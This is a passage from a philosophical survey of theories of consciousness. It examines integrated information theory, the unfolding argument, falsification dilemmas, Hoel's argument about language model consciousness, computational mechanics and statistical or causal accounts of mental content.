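Shevlin describes three replies. A theorist can accept that the machine is conscious, as Tononi does, but many people would then feel bound to give it some moral status, and the theory would no longer organise the judgements we started with. A theorist can also deny that the machine has the mechanism, for instance by arguing that its records are not genuine thoughts. This is harder for proponents of IIT, because the theory's formulas determine whether the machine has the mechanism regardless of whether its states are thoughts. Finally, a theorist can restrict the theory to humans, but must then admit that humans have something further that the machine lacks. Proponents of IIT can't do that without giving up their claim that the postulates are sufficient.

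The causal constraints that exclude the rock do not weaken this argument, because the simple machine actually satisfies them. We could require a more elaborate causal structure, but once we had specified it exactly, an engineer could look for the simplest machine that has it.

Chalmers's claim concerns the complete automaton for a mind like ours, which no simple machine implements. But the claim covers only systems that share the organisation of a mind we already know. A theory that applies to unfamiliar systems needs a more general condition, which simple machines can meet more easily.

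Shevlin tentatively suggests building our usual criteria, such as some degree of general intelligence, into how we ascribe consciousness to whole systems. The grid would fail these criteria and a computer that simulated a person might meet them, whereas IIT implies that the grid is conscious and the computer is not. However, his criteria concern broad behavioural capacities, so they could not distinguish two systems that behave alike but work differently inside. Shevlin also acknowledges that they don't identify which of a system's states are conscious. We might use them to establish that the woman looking at the red ball is conscious, but not to explain why she experiences the ball's colour and not the activity that controls her pupils.

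## The unfolding argument: the same behaviour from different causal structures

We judge what other people experience mainly by what they say and do. If two systems behave alike in every situation but differ in causal structure, we can't use this evidence to determine whether the difference matters for experience. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue from this that IIT, like every other theory that ties consciousness to causal structure, is either false or outside science. Their argument relies on "unfolding", or replacing a network that contains feedback with one that has none.

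### One gate or three

The running parity of a series of digits is 1 if the series so far contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A single XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, can track this parity. Its inputs are each new digit and its own last output, which starts at 0.

To unfold this device for a series of three digits, we put three XOR gates in a row. Gate 1 reads the first digit and a constant 0. Gate 2 reads the second digit and the output of gate 1, and gate 3 reads the third digit and the output of gate 2. For the series 1, 0, 1 we get:

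| Digit | Single gate reads | Single gate gives | Gate at work in the row | It reads | It gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and its last output, 0 | 1 | gate 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 and its last output, 1 | 1 | gate 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 and its last output, 1 | 0 | gate 3 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

The two devices behave the same on all eight possible series, because each gate in the row does what the single gate does at the corresponding step. The single gate affects its own next state, but no gate in the row affects itself or an earlier gate. Under the formulas in the 2022 preprint of IIT's current version, which hold the incoming digit fixed, the single gate has 1 ibit of integrated information and the row has none.

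A fourth digit requires a fourth gate. More generally, a network of m units that runs for T steps unfolds into m × T units. If millisecond steps were fine enough to describe the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex, an hour of their activity would unfold into about 6 × 10¹⁶ units. That number is finite, but no finite row can handle a series that never ends.

The row of gates is not a trivial implementation, because each gate responds to the one before it and the row gives the right answer for every series of the right length. The replayed brain, by contrast, would repeat the same activity whatever light we showed it. Unfolding removes only the feedback and leaves cause and effect in place, so it is a problem for theories that require feedback, but not for the weaker requirement that a system's active parts affect one another.

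### The four premises

Doerig and colleagues aim their argument at IIT and at recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback in the cortex. They give four premises:

1. Scientists who study consciousness rely on physical measurements based on subjective reports.
2. For any system with feedback, there is a system without feedback that has the same input-output function, and vice versa.
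3. No experiment based on physical measurement can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings.
4. We can't assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because we are trying to find out how the brain gives rise to it.

Suppose a theory implies that a system with feedback is conscious and its unfolded twin is not. By the first three premises, every report that supports the theory's claim about one system counts against its claim about the other. The theory's defenders could reply that the twin's structure makes it unconscious, but by the fourth premise they would be assuming what they need to show. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are false if their defenders accept that the twin can be conscious, and untestable if they don't.

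For the second premise, they cite theorems that networks with and without feedback can both approximate any input-output function as closely as we like. They also argue that we can make Φ as high as we like without changing a network's behaviour. To do this, we take a network without feedback and insert a highly integrated device, such as Aaronson's polynomial evaluator, followed by a network that undoes the device's calculation. If we instead insert a network with the causal structure that the theory assigns to the smell of ham, the system may report seeing a cat while, according to the theory, it smells ham.

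In their most useful example, surgeons replace only the part of a woman's brain that processes sound, using an implant that contains no feedback. The implant receives and sends the same impulses as the original tissue, so the rest of her brain works as before. She still says that the drizzle of the rain is music to her ears, but if recurrent processing theory is right, she may no longer hear anything.

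That depends on whether recurrent processing is a feature of an algorithm or of a physical causal structure, and Chandaria and colleagues point out that the theory can be read either way. The row of XOR gates carries out the parity algorithm step by step, using each result in the next step, although no signal returns to the same gate. If recurrence in the algorithm is enough, the implant could preserve the woman's hearing, and the theory would avoid the dilemma. IIT can't be read this way because it is by definition about the physical structure.

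### Toll counters

Proponents of IIT accept the premise about equivalent systems. Albantakis and colleagues describe three coin-counting circuits that have the same input-output function and go through equivalent sequences of overall states. But the circuits divide into different complexes, the sets of units that count as conscious subjects under the theory. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that an unconscious system could do anything a conscious one does.

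Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, work out a similar case in detail. Their tollbooth lifts its barrier after eight quarters. Its circuit has three bits, which give it exactly eight states, one for each stage of the count. Hanson and Walker build it twice, with different codes for the same stages:

| Coins counted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
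|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit with feedback | 000 | 110 | 010 | 101 | 111 | 011 | 001 | 100 |
| One-way circuit | 000 | 100 | 010 | 110 | 001 | 101 | 011 | 111 |

After the eighth coin, both circuits return to 000 and the barrier lifts. In the one-way circuit, the first bit flips at every coin, the second flips if the first is 1, and the third flips if the first two are both 1, so influence runs only from left to right. In the other circuit, the first bit depends on the other two and they depend on it. Hanson and Walker used the version of the theory current at the time to calculate Φ, which was positive for every state of the circuit with feedback and zero for every state of the one-way circuit.

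Both of Hanson and Walker's circuits have three bits and eight states, so defenders of IIT can't say here, as they sometimes do of unfolded systems, that the two differ in size or efficiency as well as feedback. We could dismiss the swapping pair's second description, which had no integration, as an odd account of the same hardware, but Hanson and Walker's two codes belong to different pieces of hardware, so under IIT they must count as different systems.

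However, they use "feed-forward" loosely enough to allow a bit to read its own last state, so the single parity gate would also count as feed-forward. Under IIT's 2023 formulas, the first bit of the one-way circuit, which reverses itself at every coin, would have 1 ibit by itself. The example therefore shows that a subject made of all three bits can disappear without any change in behaviour, but it doesn't show that the circuit contains no consciousness by the theory's standards.

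Not every computation has a feed-forward equivalent of the same size. The method in Hanson and Walker (2019), *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, works only if the system's states can be repeatedly divided in half so that states in the same group always move to the same next group. For other computations, a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes still guarantees a feed-forward equivalent, but it may need more states. When it does, feedback has the practical benefit of requiring fewer states, which may be why evolution produced so much of it.

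### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2021) argue that unfolding is one case of a problem that affects nearly every theory of consciousness. In their framework, a theory predicts the subject's experience from internal data, such as a brain scan, and the experimenter infers that experience from reports or other behaviour. The theory fails if the inferred experience isn't among those it predicts.

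Suppose we can replace one system with another that gives the same reports but has such different internal data that the theory's predictions for the two are incompatible. The experimenter infers the same experience in both cases. That experience can't match both predictions, so the inference or at least one prediction is wrong. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if internal data can vary independently of reports, such a replacement exists for every possible report. They assume only that the theory doesn't make the same prediction about everything. So either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

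One could avoid this result by defining consciousness in terms of what a subject can report. Some versions of global workspace theory arguably do this by identifying consciousness with information available for report. But if the reports fully determine the predictions, no experiment could produce a mismatch between the two. Kleiner and Hoel conclude in their other theorem that such a theory is either already false or impossible to test.

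This creates a difficulty for Doerig and colleagues, who exempt functionalist theories from their argument. They sketch a global workspace without feedback, in which each layer of a network copies the shared information to the next layer, where other processes can access it. If only the function matters, unfolding is not a problem for the theory. But most functionalists also care how a system produces its behaviour. Chalmers, for example, used automata with parts to distinguish machines such as his primality tester and his zero-printer. Hanson and Walker's toll counters implement the same automaton with undivided states but different automata with parts. A view that bases minds on automata with parts therefore faces the same problem of evidence as IIT.

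Kleiner and Hoel explain why other sciences don't have this problem. A physicist who thinks temperature depends on the motion of molecules can measure the temperature with a thermometer and the motion by another method. For consciousness, both kinds of data come from the same physical system, and nobody has a separate instrument for measuring experience.

Their proof covers every system that an experimenter could in principle use. One might try to avoid it by testing theories only on humans, but they object that an octopus acting as if in pain would then be no evidence against a theory on which it felt no pain. They add that stimulating a human brain might also change the relevant internal data while leaving the report the same. These are good reasons not to ignore animals, but we can take an octopus's behaviour seriously without trusting every possible machine as much. A scream on stage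 is weaker evidence of pain than one in a hospital, because we know another reason for it. Likewise, if an engineer designed a network specifically to reproduce a person's reports, we know why it produces them. This defence limits the theorem's reach, but it provides no evidence that the network feels nothing.

### Evidence from one's own experience

Several replies to Doerig and colleagues question whether evidence about consciousness must come from reports. Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues argue that the premises already assume a behaviourist or functionalist view. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), their reply in effect adds "except for consciousness" to the claim that experiments can't distinguish the two systems. The systems may then differ in experience even if no experiment could detect the difference. That may well be true, but if so, the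 theory's claim about the unfolded system can't be tested.

*What we are is more than what we do*, by Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, argues that a science of consciousness has to explain experience itself, and that reports and neural activity are only substitutes for it. A person who looks at a dot on a blank screen experiences a wide space around the dot. A camera can detect the dot without containing anything that corresponds to that space. On this view, a theory gains support by accounting for every feature of an experience, and an unfolded system has no causal structure that could account for any of them.

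The philosopher Niccolò Negro also suggested in 2020 that theories built on the structure of experience might be immune to the argument. Kleiner and Hoel reply that this would work only if experience led to exactly one theory, and then there would be nothing left to test. IIT's axioms don't determine its formula, as its 2026 revision illustrates, so its proponents need other evidence to choose between versions.

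A first-person experiment wouldn't supply it. Suppose surgeons fit the implant for hearing alongside the original tissue and let the patient switch between them while she listens to the rain. If feedback is necessary for hearing, she stops hearing the rain whenever she switches to the implant. But the rest of her brain receives the same signals either way, so she would still believe she hears rain and would later remember hearing it. Mallah's partial-brain argument allows for such a loss, but the patient could never discover it.

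Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) go further in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, arguing that if IIT is right, both the level and the content of consciousness are epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effects. We then couldn't trust reports about experience, including those on which IIT bases its axioms, so anyone who accepts IIT ought to reject its foundations.

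The claim about effects seems too strong, because the feedback in a woman's brain can help cause her to say she hears rain even if an implant without feedback could have produced the same words. But their point about trust still holds, as it did for Shanahan's Twin Tononi, because she would find the axioms just as obvious with the implant switched on.

### Cuts, electrodes and the size of a skull

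The premise that there is always an equivalent system without feedback depends on what we count as an input. Besides showing people pictures, brain researchers stimulate the brain with electrodes and magnetic pulses. Doerig and colleagues treat these as further inputs, which an unfolded network can also be designed to handle.

A cut is harder to treat as an input. Suppose we give both parity devices the series 1, 1, 1 and sever one connection in each, so that the gate reads 0 in place of the missing signal:

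| Device | Outputs when intact | Connection cut | Outputs after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gate | 1, 0, 1 | from the gate back to itself | 1, 1, 1 |
| Row of three gates | 1, 0, 1 | from gate 1 to gate 2 | 1, 1, 0 |

The single gate uses the same connection at every step, so one cut affects the whole series. To get the same result from the row, we must cut both its connections. Marius Usher made a general objection of this kind in 2021, arguing that the equivalence holds for fixed functions from inputs to outputs but not for how networks respond to structural damage.

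Usher seems right that a surgeon could distinguish the devices. One could build a larger row that accepts "the connection is cut" as an extra input, but its designer would have to anticipate every intervention the surgeon might make. Even so, the cut reveals only that the devices have different structures, which nobody disputes. It doesn't indicate which structure, if either, comes with experience.

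Others doubt that an unfolded brain is possible. Doerig and colleagues concede that it would be impractical, which they say is why brains contain feedback. Feedback lets a brain do more with fewer neurons, so it can fit inside a skull and run on little energy. They accept that measures inspired by IIT may therefore be good signs of consciousness in humans, just as a wet street is a good sign of rain but isn't what rain consists in. If no unfolded brain ever exists, IIT will never give a wrong answer about one, but the available evidence will also fit the view that only function matters.

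The premise about brain activity looks weaker. We can learn which kinds of activity go with consciousness instead of assuming it at the start, as doctors did before they used the perturbational complexity index on patients who couldn't speak. We could try to extend what we learn from ordinary brains to unfolded ones in the same way. But an awake human brain has feedback, broadcasts information and produces sensible reports all at once, and an unfolded brain would have only some of these features. We couldn't learn from human data alone which of them to rely on.

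### Hoel's argument about language models

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (December 2025), Erik Hoel uses the dilemma to argue against consciousness in AI systems. He considers a language model that has no added tools or memory and does not learn after its release. He compares it with a network that has a single layer between input and output, and with a lookup table. All three could in principle have the same input-output function.

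Hoel argues that a theory could attribute consciousness to a lookup table only on the basis of its input-output function, and that a theory based on that alone is untestable, which he calls trivial. To be testable, a theory on which the language model is conscious must rely on some property that the model has and the table lacks, such as its many layers. But replacing the model with the table removes that property without changing the outputs, so the theory is false by Kleiner and Hoel's argument. Hoel concludes that language models of this kind are not conscious.

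He extends the argument to functionalist theories by using the shortest program for a given function. For example, Chalmers's primality tester always prints 0, so the shortest program with the same outputs just prints 0. If a theory attributes an experience to the tester but not to the short program, its predictions for the two differ even though their reports are the same. If it treats the two alike, then under that theory the tester's division doesn't affect whether it has an experience.

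The argument's weak step is the move from what we can test to what exists. A reader of Hoel's site, The Intrinsic Perspective, objected that there may be things about which nobody can form a falsifiable theory. Hoel acknowledges in the paper that he assumes that an informative scientific theory of consciousness exists and that trivial theories are false. Without these assumptions, his proof shows at most that no testable theory could classify these models as conscious. In *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, jacktlab adds that Hoel must also assume that illusionism (the view that phenomenal consciousness is a kind of illusion) and interactionist dualism (the view that a non-physical mind affects the body) are false.

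The lookup table is also a strange basis for a proof, because it may be impossible to build. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 fragments, and the table needs an entry for each. In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, julianrdcosta argues that even a civilisation with a galaxy's energy couldn't build it. The one-layer network may be less extreme, but Hoel still needs the table to show that the network isn't conscious.

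Hoel thinks humans escape this argument because they continue to learn. A brain that changes with every experience has no fixed input-output function for a static network to copy. But Chalmers's table lists an output for every series of inputs, so over a finite lifetime it could include the effects of learning. If a table that can't be built can be used in an argument against consciousness in a language model, it is hard to see why a larger one couldn't be used in the same argument about a person.

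### The 2025 test and the dispute over scientific status

Experimenters have tested IIT on ordinary brains. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an adversarial test, in which supporters of IIT and of global neuronal workspace theory agreed beforehand on what each theory predicted. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull.

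Supporters of IIT had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as a picture was in view. The researchers found the lasting activity but not the lasting synchronisation. Supporters of workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, but this was mostly absent. Hoel cites the comparison as a sign that even careful, well-funded collaborations fail to decide between theories.

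The missing synchronisation counts against what IIT's supporters expected of the brain, but the experiment didn't test the theory's causal requirement. The researchers measured activity, whereas IIT concerns how the brain's parts would affect one another if someone put them in different states. To derive a prediction about the back of the cortex, the theory's supporters also had to assume that the connections there produce the most integrated information. Most importantly, every participant had a brain with feedback. A test of the requirement would compare subjects who behave alike but differ in causal structure, and the unfolding argument implies that their reports couldn't settle whether the requirement holds. Recordings of their neural activity might not settle it either, since an exact replay of the kind Gidon and colleagues describe would produce the same activity.

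The dispute about whether IIT is scientific is largely about this problem. In March 2025 a large group of researchers, writing as IIT-Concerned, argued in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (Nature Neuroscience) that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and colleagues answered in the same journal that a science of consciousness should start from experience, not from functions. Barrett and colleagues think misunderstandings of the theory have hindered the debate.

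Barrett and colleagues distinguish two versions of IIT. The strong version says that experience everywhere is identical to the structure the formula describes, and only this version implies anything about an unfolded brain. The weak version uses integrated information to explain states of consciousness in particular experimental settings. Experiments could refute the weak version, and the unfolding argument gives no reason to call it unscientific.

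A theory can be scientific even if one of its implications can't be tested. General relativity describes the inside of black holes, from which no observer can send back a report, and physicists take the description seriously because the theory has passed precise tests elsewhere. The strong version of IIT could earn similar trust if its exact formula predicted the experiences of people with ordinary brains better than rival theories do. Nobody can yet calculate the formula for a brain, so it hasn't been tested this way.

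## Statistical regularities over time as a constraint

Recordings of a system's activity can't show that it has the causal structure IIT requires. But a long recording can show that the system meets a weaker requirement, which is that the states we map to a computation keep following a stable pattern. The system's parts don't have to cause one another's changes to meet this requirement.

Suppose we fix a mapping f from physical states to abstract states and a rule that gives the probability of each next abstract state. The system meets the requirement if its mapped states still follow the rule in periods we didn't use to choose f.

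A rock fails this test. Suppose it goes through 1,000 random states while someone tosses a coin 1,000 times. If we label each state with the result of the toss made at that moment, the labels match every toss. This is unimpressive, because we picked the labeling that fits from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ones. Now suppose someone tosses the coin another 1,000 times while the rock goes through new states. However we label these states before seeing the tosses, we should expect about 500 matches, with a standard deviation of about 16.

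If the rock's earlier states make no difference to the probabilities of its later ones, then under any fixed mapping from states to labels, the earlier labels make no difference to the probabilities of the later labels. The rock therefore can't keep following a rule such as "B comes after A".

However, the date on which a theorist writes down a mapping can't affect what a rock experiences. If the rock never repeats a state, some mapping matches the coin throughout the rock's history, although nobody could have picked it out beforehand. To exclude that mapping too, we need a definition of a pattern that doesn't depend on what anyone knew.

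### Patterns that shorten a description

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, says that a pattern exists in some data if a description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone can find that description. His example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where ten black dots alternate with ten white ones. A complete list takes 900 bits, but the rule takes only a few words.

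If some dots break the rule, we have to add the exceptions. When a share q of the dots are exceptions, the best code needs about 900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] bits to specify them:

| Dots that break the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

So a pattern can tolerate a lot of noise. The rock has no pattern to begin with, because its mapping takes one bit for each of the 1,000 states, as many as recording the tosses directly would take.

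Putnam calls his whole list of unrelated total states "a", but the name does not shorten the mapping. Dennett rejects the same shortcut for his pictures, because a general system would need a different name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures, and most names would be as long as the pictures' complete descriptions.

A complicated mapping can still satisfy this constraint. Dennett describes a chess-playing computer built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Someone who has worked out which groups of cells stand for which moves can predict the future of trillions of cells by looking for a good move.

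Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, describes Dennett's patterns as regularities that exist objectively because of mathematical facts about compression. But Dennett also argues that the same data can contain two conflicting patterns. Two people might predict a woman's choices using different theories of her beliefs, each sometimes right when the other is wrong. Both could make money betting on their predictions, and Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which theory describes her real beliefs. He leaves the choice of theory to the observer, which may be acceptable for beliefs but not for conscious experiences such as a toothache.

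### Grouping pasts by the futures they predict

Computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of structure in random processes, leaves less to the observer. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, start with a process that produces a series of symbols. They put two pasts, x and x′, in the same group if

P(future | x) = P(future | x′)

for every possible future. They call these groups causal states, although the definition uses only probabilities and no interventions. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes them as minimal sufficient statistics for prediction, meaning that they keep everything in the past that helps to predict the future and nothing else. *Computational Mechanics* (1999) proves that they are the smallest set of states that predicts as accurately as possible, and that no other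 set of that kind exists.

If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of time that the process spends in each causal state, its statistical complexity is

C = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

This is the amount of information about the past that the process stores. We can calculate it for three simple processes:

- **A fair coin.** Every past gives the same prediction, so there is one causal state, and C = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits.
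- **An alternating sequence, 0101….** A past that ends in 0 predicts 1, and a past that ends in 1 predicts 0. The process spends half its time in each state, so C = ½ + ½ = 1 bit.
- **The golden mean process.** This never produces two 0s in a row, and after a 1 it is equally likely to produce 0 or 1. If p is the share of 1s, then the share of 0s is p/2, because a 0 follows half of the 1s and none of the 0s. So p = 2/3, and C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3), or about 0.92 bits.

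Complexity is different from unpredictability. The coin is the least predictable of the three, but its complexity is zero because it stores nothing. Different patterns can have the same complexity. Barnett and Crutchfield describe the even process, in which 1s come only in blocks of even length, and its complexity is also about 0.92 bits.

We can therefore require more than the right number before saying that a system follows a computation's pattern. Its causal states must also correspond to the computation's states and have the same transition probabilities. A rock with random states has a single causal state, so it matches only a machine with no memory. The probabilities determine the groups, so nobody has to choose them. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* compares its own method of grouping internal states by their future behaviour to this construction.

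### A counter and the choice of variables

The probabilities determine the groups only after we have decided what to record. Suppose a counter repeatedly runs through 0, 1, 2 and 3:

| What we record | Sequence | Causal states | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| the reading | 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 1 if the reading is odd | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 1 if the reading is below 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

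A poor choice of variables can also hide a pattern completely. For example, two lamps could each look as random as a coin toss but agree at every odd second and differ at every even one. A record of either lamp alone has a complexity of 0 bits, while a record of whether they agree has a complexity of 1 bit.

*Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States* warns that we generally can't find the right states for measuring complexity just by sorting measurements into a few symbols. It recommends causal states as a solution. But causal states are only a way to group the histories in a given record, and, as with the lamps, we can miss a pattern by recording the wrong thing.

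We could label the readings of a longer counter, like those of Chalmers's clock, with the successive states of an automaton for seeing a red ball. Unlike the labels on the random rock, these labels would work again on every later cycle. So even if we tested mappings on new data, we would still need to limit how much of the computation a mapping may do.

One could instead require the right response to inputs. Barnett and Crutchfield extend their method to systems with inputs by grouping joint histories of inputs and outputs that give the same probabilities of later outputs for every later series of inputs. If the computation responds to inputs, the counter fails this version, as Chalmers's clock did.

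### Covariation with what a state stands for

Regularities might also determine what a state represents. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that, roughly, a signal carries the information that a ball is red if the ball is certain to be red given the signal. *Information and Content* counts his theory among the earliest systematic accounts of content. The theory has difficulty accounting for error. If a state sometimes occurs when the ball is orange, it doesn't guarantee that the ball is red, so on this definition it can't wrongly represent an orange ball as red.

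Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) allows for error by using a comparison instead of requiring certainty. According to Artiga and Sebastián's *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, one of Usher's conditions is that a state carries more mutual information about what it represents than about anything else. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another.

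Suppose that red, orange and green balls are equally common, and that a group of cells fires at 90% of red balls, 30% of orange ones and no green ones, or 40% of balls overall. We can measure the link between firing and a colour by log₂ [P(firing | colour) / P(firing)], which is log₂(0.9/0.4) = 1.17 for red and log₂(0.3/0.4) = −0.42 for orange. The cells therefore represent red, and they misrepresent an orange ball when it makes them fire. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, similarly point out that a theory based on positive correlation leaves room for mistakes.

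This excludes the rock, whose labels matched the first 1,000 tosses but give no information about later ones. Covariation isn't enough for a conscious representation, though. The mercury in a thermometer covaries reliably with temperature, but few people think it experiences warmth.

### Agreement without contact

Two things can covary without affecting each other. Suppose a clockmaker sets two accurate clocks to the same time and seals them in separate rooms. If we know the hour on one, we know the hour on the other, so the mutual information between the two hours is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits, the maximum for two twelve-hour dials. But if we turn the hands of one clock, this has no effect on the other.

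On a purely statistical account, each clock would represent the other equally well, because mutual information is the same in both directions. Usher's theory avoids this result because it uses statistics only to choose among a state's possible causes, and takes the state to represent the most likely one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* accordingly lists it among the more purely causal theories.

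Dennett claims that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the kind he describes has found a causal power. His example is a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch", which attracts a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people in New York understand it. We can test whether the sign has this power by changing its wording. But the claim doesn't hold for every predictive pattern. One clock's reading can perfectly predict another's, even though changing the first clock has no effect on the second.

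A film of a brain is a similar case. Suppose a camera records every neuron in the woman's brain for a day while she looks at balls of different colours. The film contains all the regularities of that day's activity, and a rule fitted to the morning would predict the afternoon. But no frame produces the next one, and painting over a neuron in one frame would not change the frames that follow. Like the replay of recorded activity into real neurons, the film reproduces the pattern of activity without the interaction between neurons.

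A defender of the regularity requirement could point out that a second showing of the film would be exactly the same as the first, whereas the woman's brain would behave a little differently on another day. The film also wouldn't change if we held a new ball up to the screen. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* excludes such cases by definition, since it doesn't accept a correspondence based on a single recorded run.

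Requiring statistical regularity over time does not exclude a live broadcast. Suppose sensors in the woman's brain control a screen with one point of light for each neuron. The screen follows the same statistical rules as her brain for as long as she lives, and it responds to red and green balls as her neurons do. If regularity were enough for experience, the screen would see the ball too. The two differ only when we intervene, because silencing a neuron changes other neurons, while covering a point of light has no effect on the other points.

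The statistical pattern shared by the brain and the screen doesn't include the fact that the brain drives the screen and not the other way round. One might sensibly reply that the pattern belongs to the brain and the screen merely displays it, but that reply relies on this fact.

### The free-energy principle and causal flow

Wiese and Friston (2021), in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, begin with a system's statistics and add a causal condition. The free-energy principle describes systems that keep themselves within a characteristic range of states, as a human body stays near 37°C. It divides the relevant states into internal states μ, external states η and blanket states b, which include the senses and the means of acting. Once we know the blanket states, the internal and external states give no further information about each other:

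p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

The principle treats the internal states as encoding a probability distribution q(η), in effect a guess about the outside world. The system's free energy is

F = −log p(b) + D[q(η) ‖ p(η | b)]

The first term is high when the blanket is in a state unusual for this system. The second measures how far the guess is from the true probabilities, and is never negative. A system with low free energy therefore stays in familiar states and guesses well. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) argues that this lets us assign content to internal states.

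Wiese and Friston distinguish the probability of a brain state from the probabilities it encodes. For example, a firing pattern might occur 5% of the time and encode a 90% chance that a ball is red. They think a computational explanation of consciousness must concern the encoded probabilities, not only the statistics of the firing.

They don't offer the free-energy principle as an account of physical computation, so other accounts have to rule out trivial implementations, such as a rock or a piece of Swiss cheese. They also say it isn't a theory of consciousness, because it applies to nearly everything.

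The statistics also don't distinguish an organism from a simulation of it. A computer could store numbers for μ, b and η and update them so that they have the same probabilities as the organism's states. Both equations would then hold for the stored numbers. Wiese and Friston want to allow that such a machine performs the right computations without being conscious, so they need a further condition.

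Their condition is that the internal, blanket and external states in the computational description must also be the system's own physical internal, blanket and external states. In an organism, the senses act on the internal states. In an ordinary computer simulating that organism, the corresponding numbers are stored in memory and influence one another only through the processor, so the causal flow is different. Chandaria and colleagues describe a similar version of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs. In this version, predictions must physically drive lower areas of the cortex while errors drive higher ones.

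Wiese and Friston consider the objection that we could call the memory cells that encode the guess "internal". Those cells would then have a blanket of their own, so the computer would seem to meet the condition. Wiese and Friston answer that a system's real blanket depends on its own dynamics. A computer can simulate many kinds of organism without its blanket changing to match theirs, and its continued existence doesn't depend on the simulation. A digital assistant, for instance, would still exist if it answered every question with nonsense.

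This answer works for a desktop computer, but it seems to add a second requirement, that the computation help the system survive. If an engineer fitted a switch that destroyed the computer whenever the simulation went wrong, the machine's existence would depend on the computation, but the numbers would still pass through the processor. The switch would probably not affect whether the machine feels anything. The condition on causal flow distinguishes the brain from the broadcast, whose points of light don't act on one another. IIT and functionalism disagree about whether a detour through a processor also matters.

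The condition concerns possible events as well as actual ones. Wiese and Friston allow that a brain without working senses or muscles might be conscious, provided it could interact with the world if someone restored the connections.

### Drifting rules and short lives

Barnett and Crutchfield assume that a process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time. They also mostly assume it is ergodic, meaning that those probabilities can be learned from one long run. Brains aren't stationary, because they learn and age.

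A sequence of 0s and 1s could alternate perfectly at first, then become random so slowly that each stretch looks stable. If the chance that the next digit differs from the last falls steadily from 100% to 50% over a million steps, it falls by only 0.05 percentage points in any thousand. But a rule that predicts every digit at the start does no better than chance by the end. If an experience depended on the alternation, there would be no obvious step at which the experience should stop.

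A learning brain may follow stable rules once our description includes the strengths of its synapses as slowly changing variables, along with how they change. Including them seems reasonable because synapses are physical parts that we can measure and alter. But if the date also counts as a variable, even Putnam's rock follows a stable rule, a calendar that lists the right label for each moment. A defender of the constraint needs a reason to accept the synapses and reject the calendar, and the obvious one is that synapses affect what neurons do.

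Drift also makes content depend on how much of the past we include. Suppose cells that have responded to red balls for twenty years begin to respond to orange ones after an injury. The cells now misrepresent orange balls as red if we calculate probabilities over the whole period, but correctly represent them as orange if we use only the past week. Isaac (2018) argues that failures of ergodicity may help explain how misrepresentation is possible, but such an account still has to say which period counts.

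Finally, suppose that some atoms by chance form an exact copy of the woman's brain, which falls apart after one second. A short run can't establish much of a pattern. Five tosses of a fair coin have a 13 in 32 chance of containing no two tails in a row, so they often look like the golden mean process. For a hundred tosses, the chance is below one in a billion. Similarly, the copy would use many of its rules once or not at all in one second.

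If the requirement concerns what actually happens over time, the copy may have no experience, even though its neurons affect one another exactly as the woman's do when she looks at the ball. Her experience during that second would then depend on what her brain did earlier or later. This conflicts with Maudlin's claim that experience depends on physical activity at the time.

A defender could count regularities across the copy's parts. The copy has billions of neurons, many of the same type, so a single second contains many instances of the rules that govern them. This helps with rules for individual neurons, but not with rules for states of the whole brain, most of which occur at most once.

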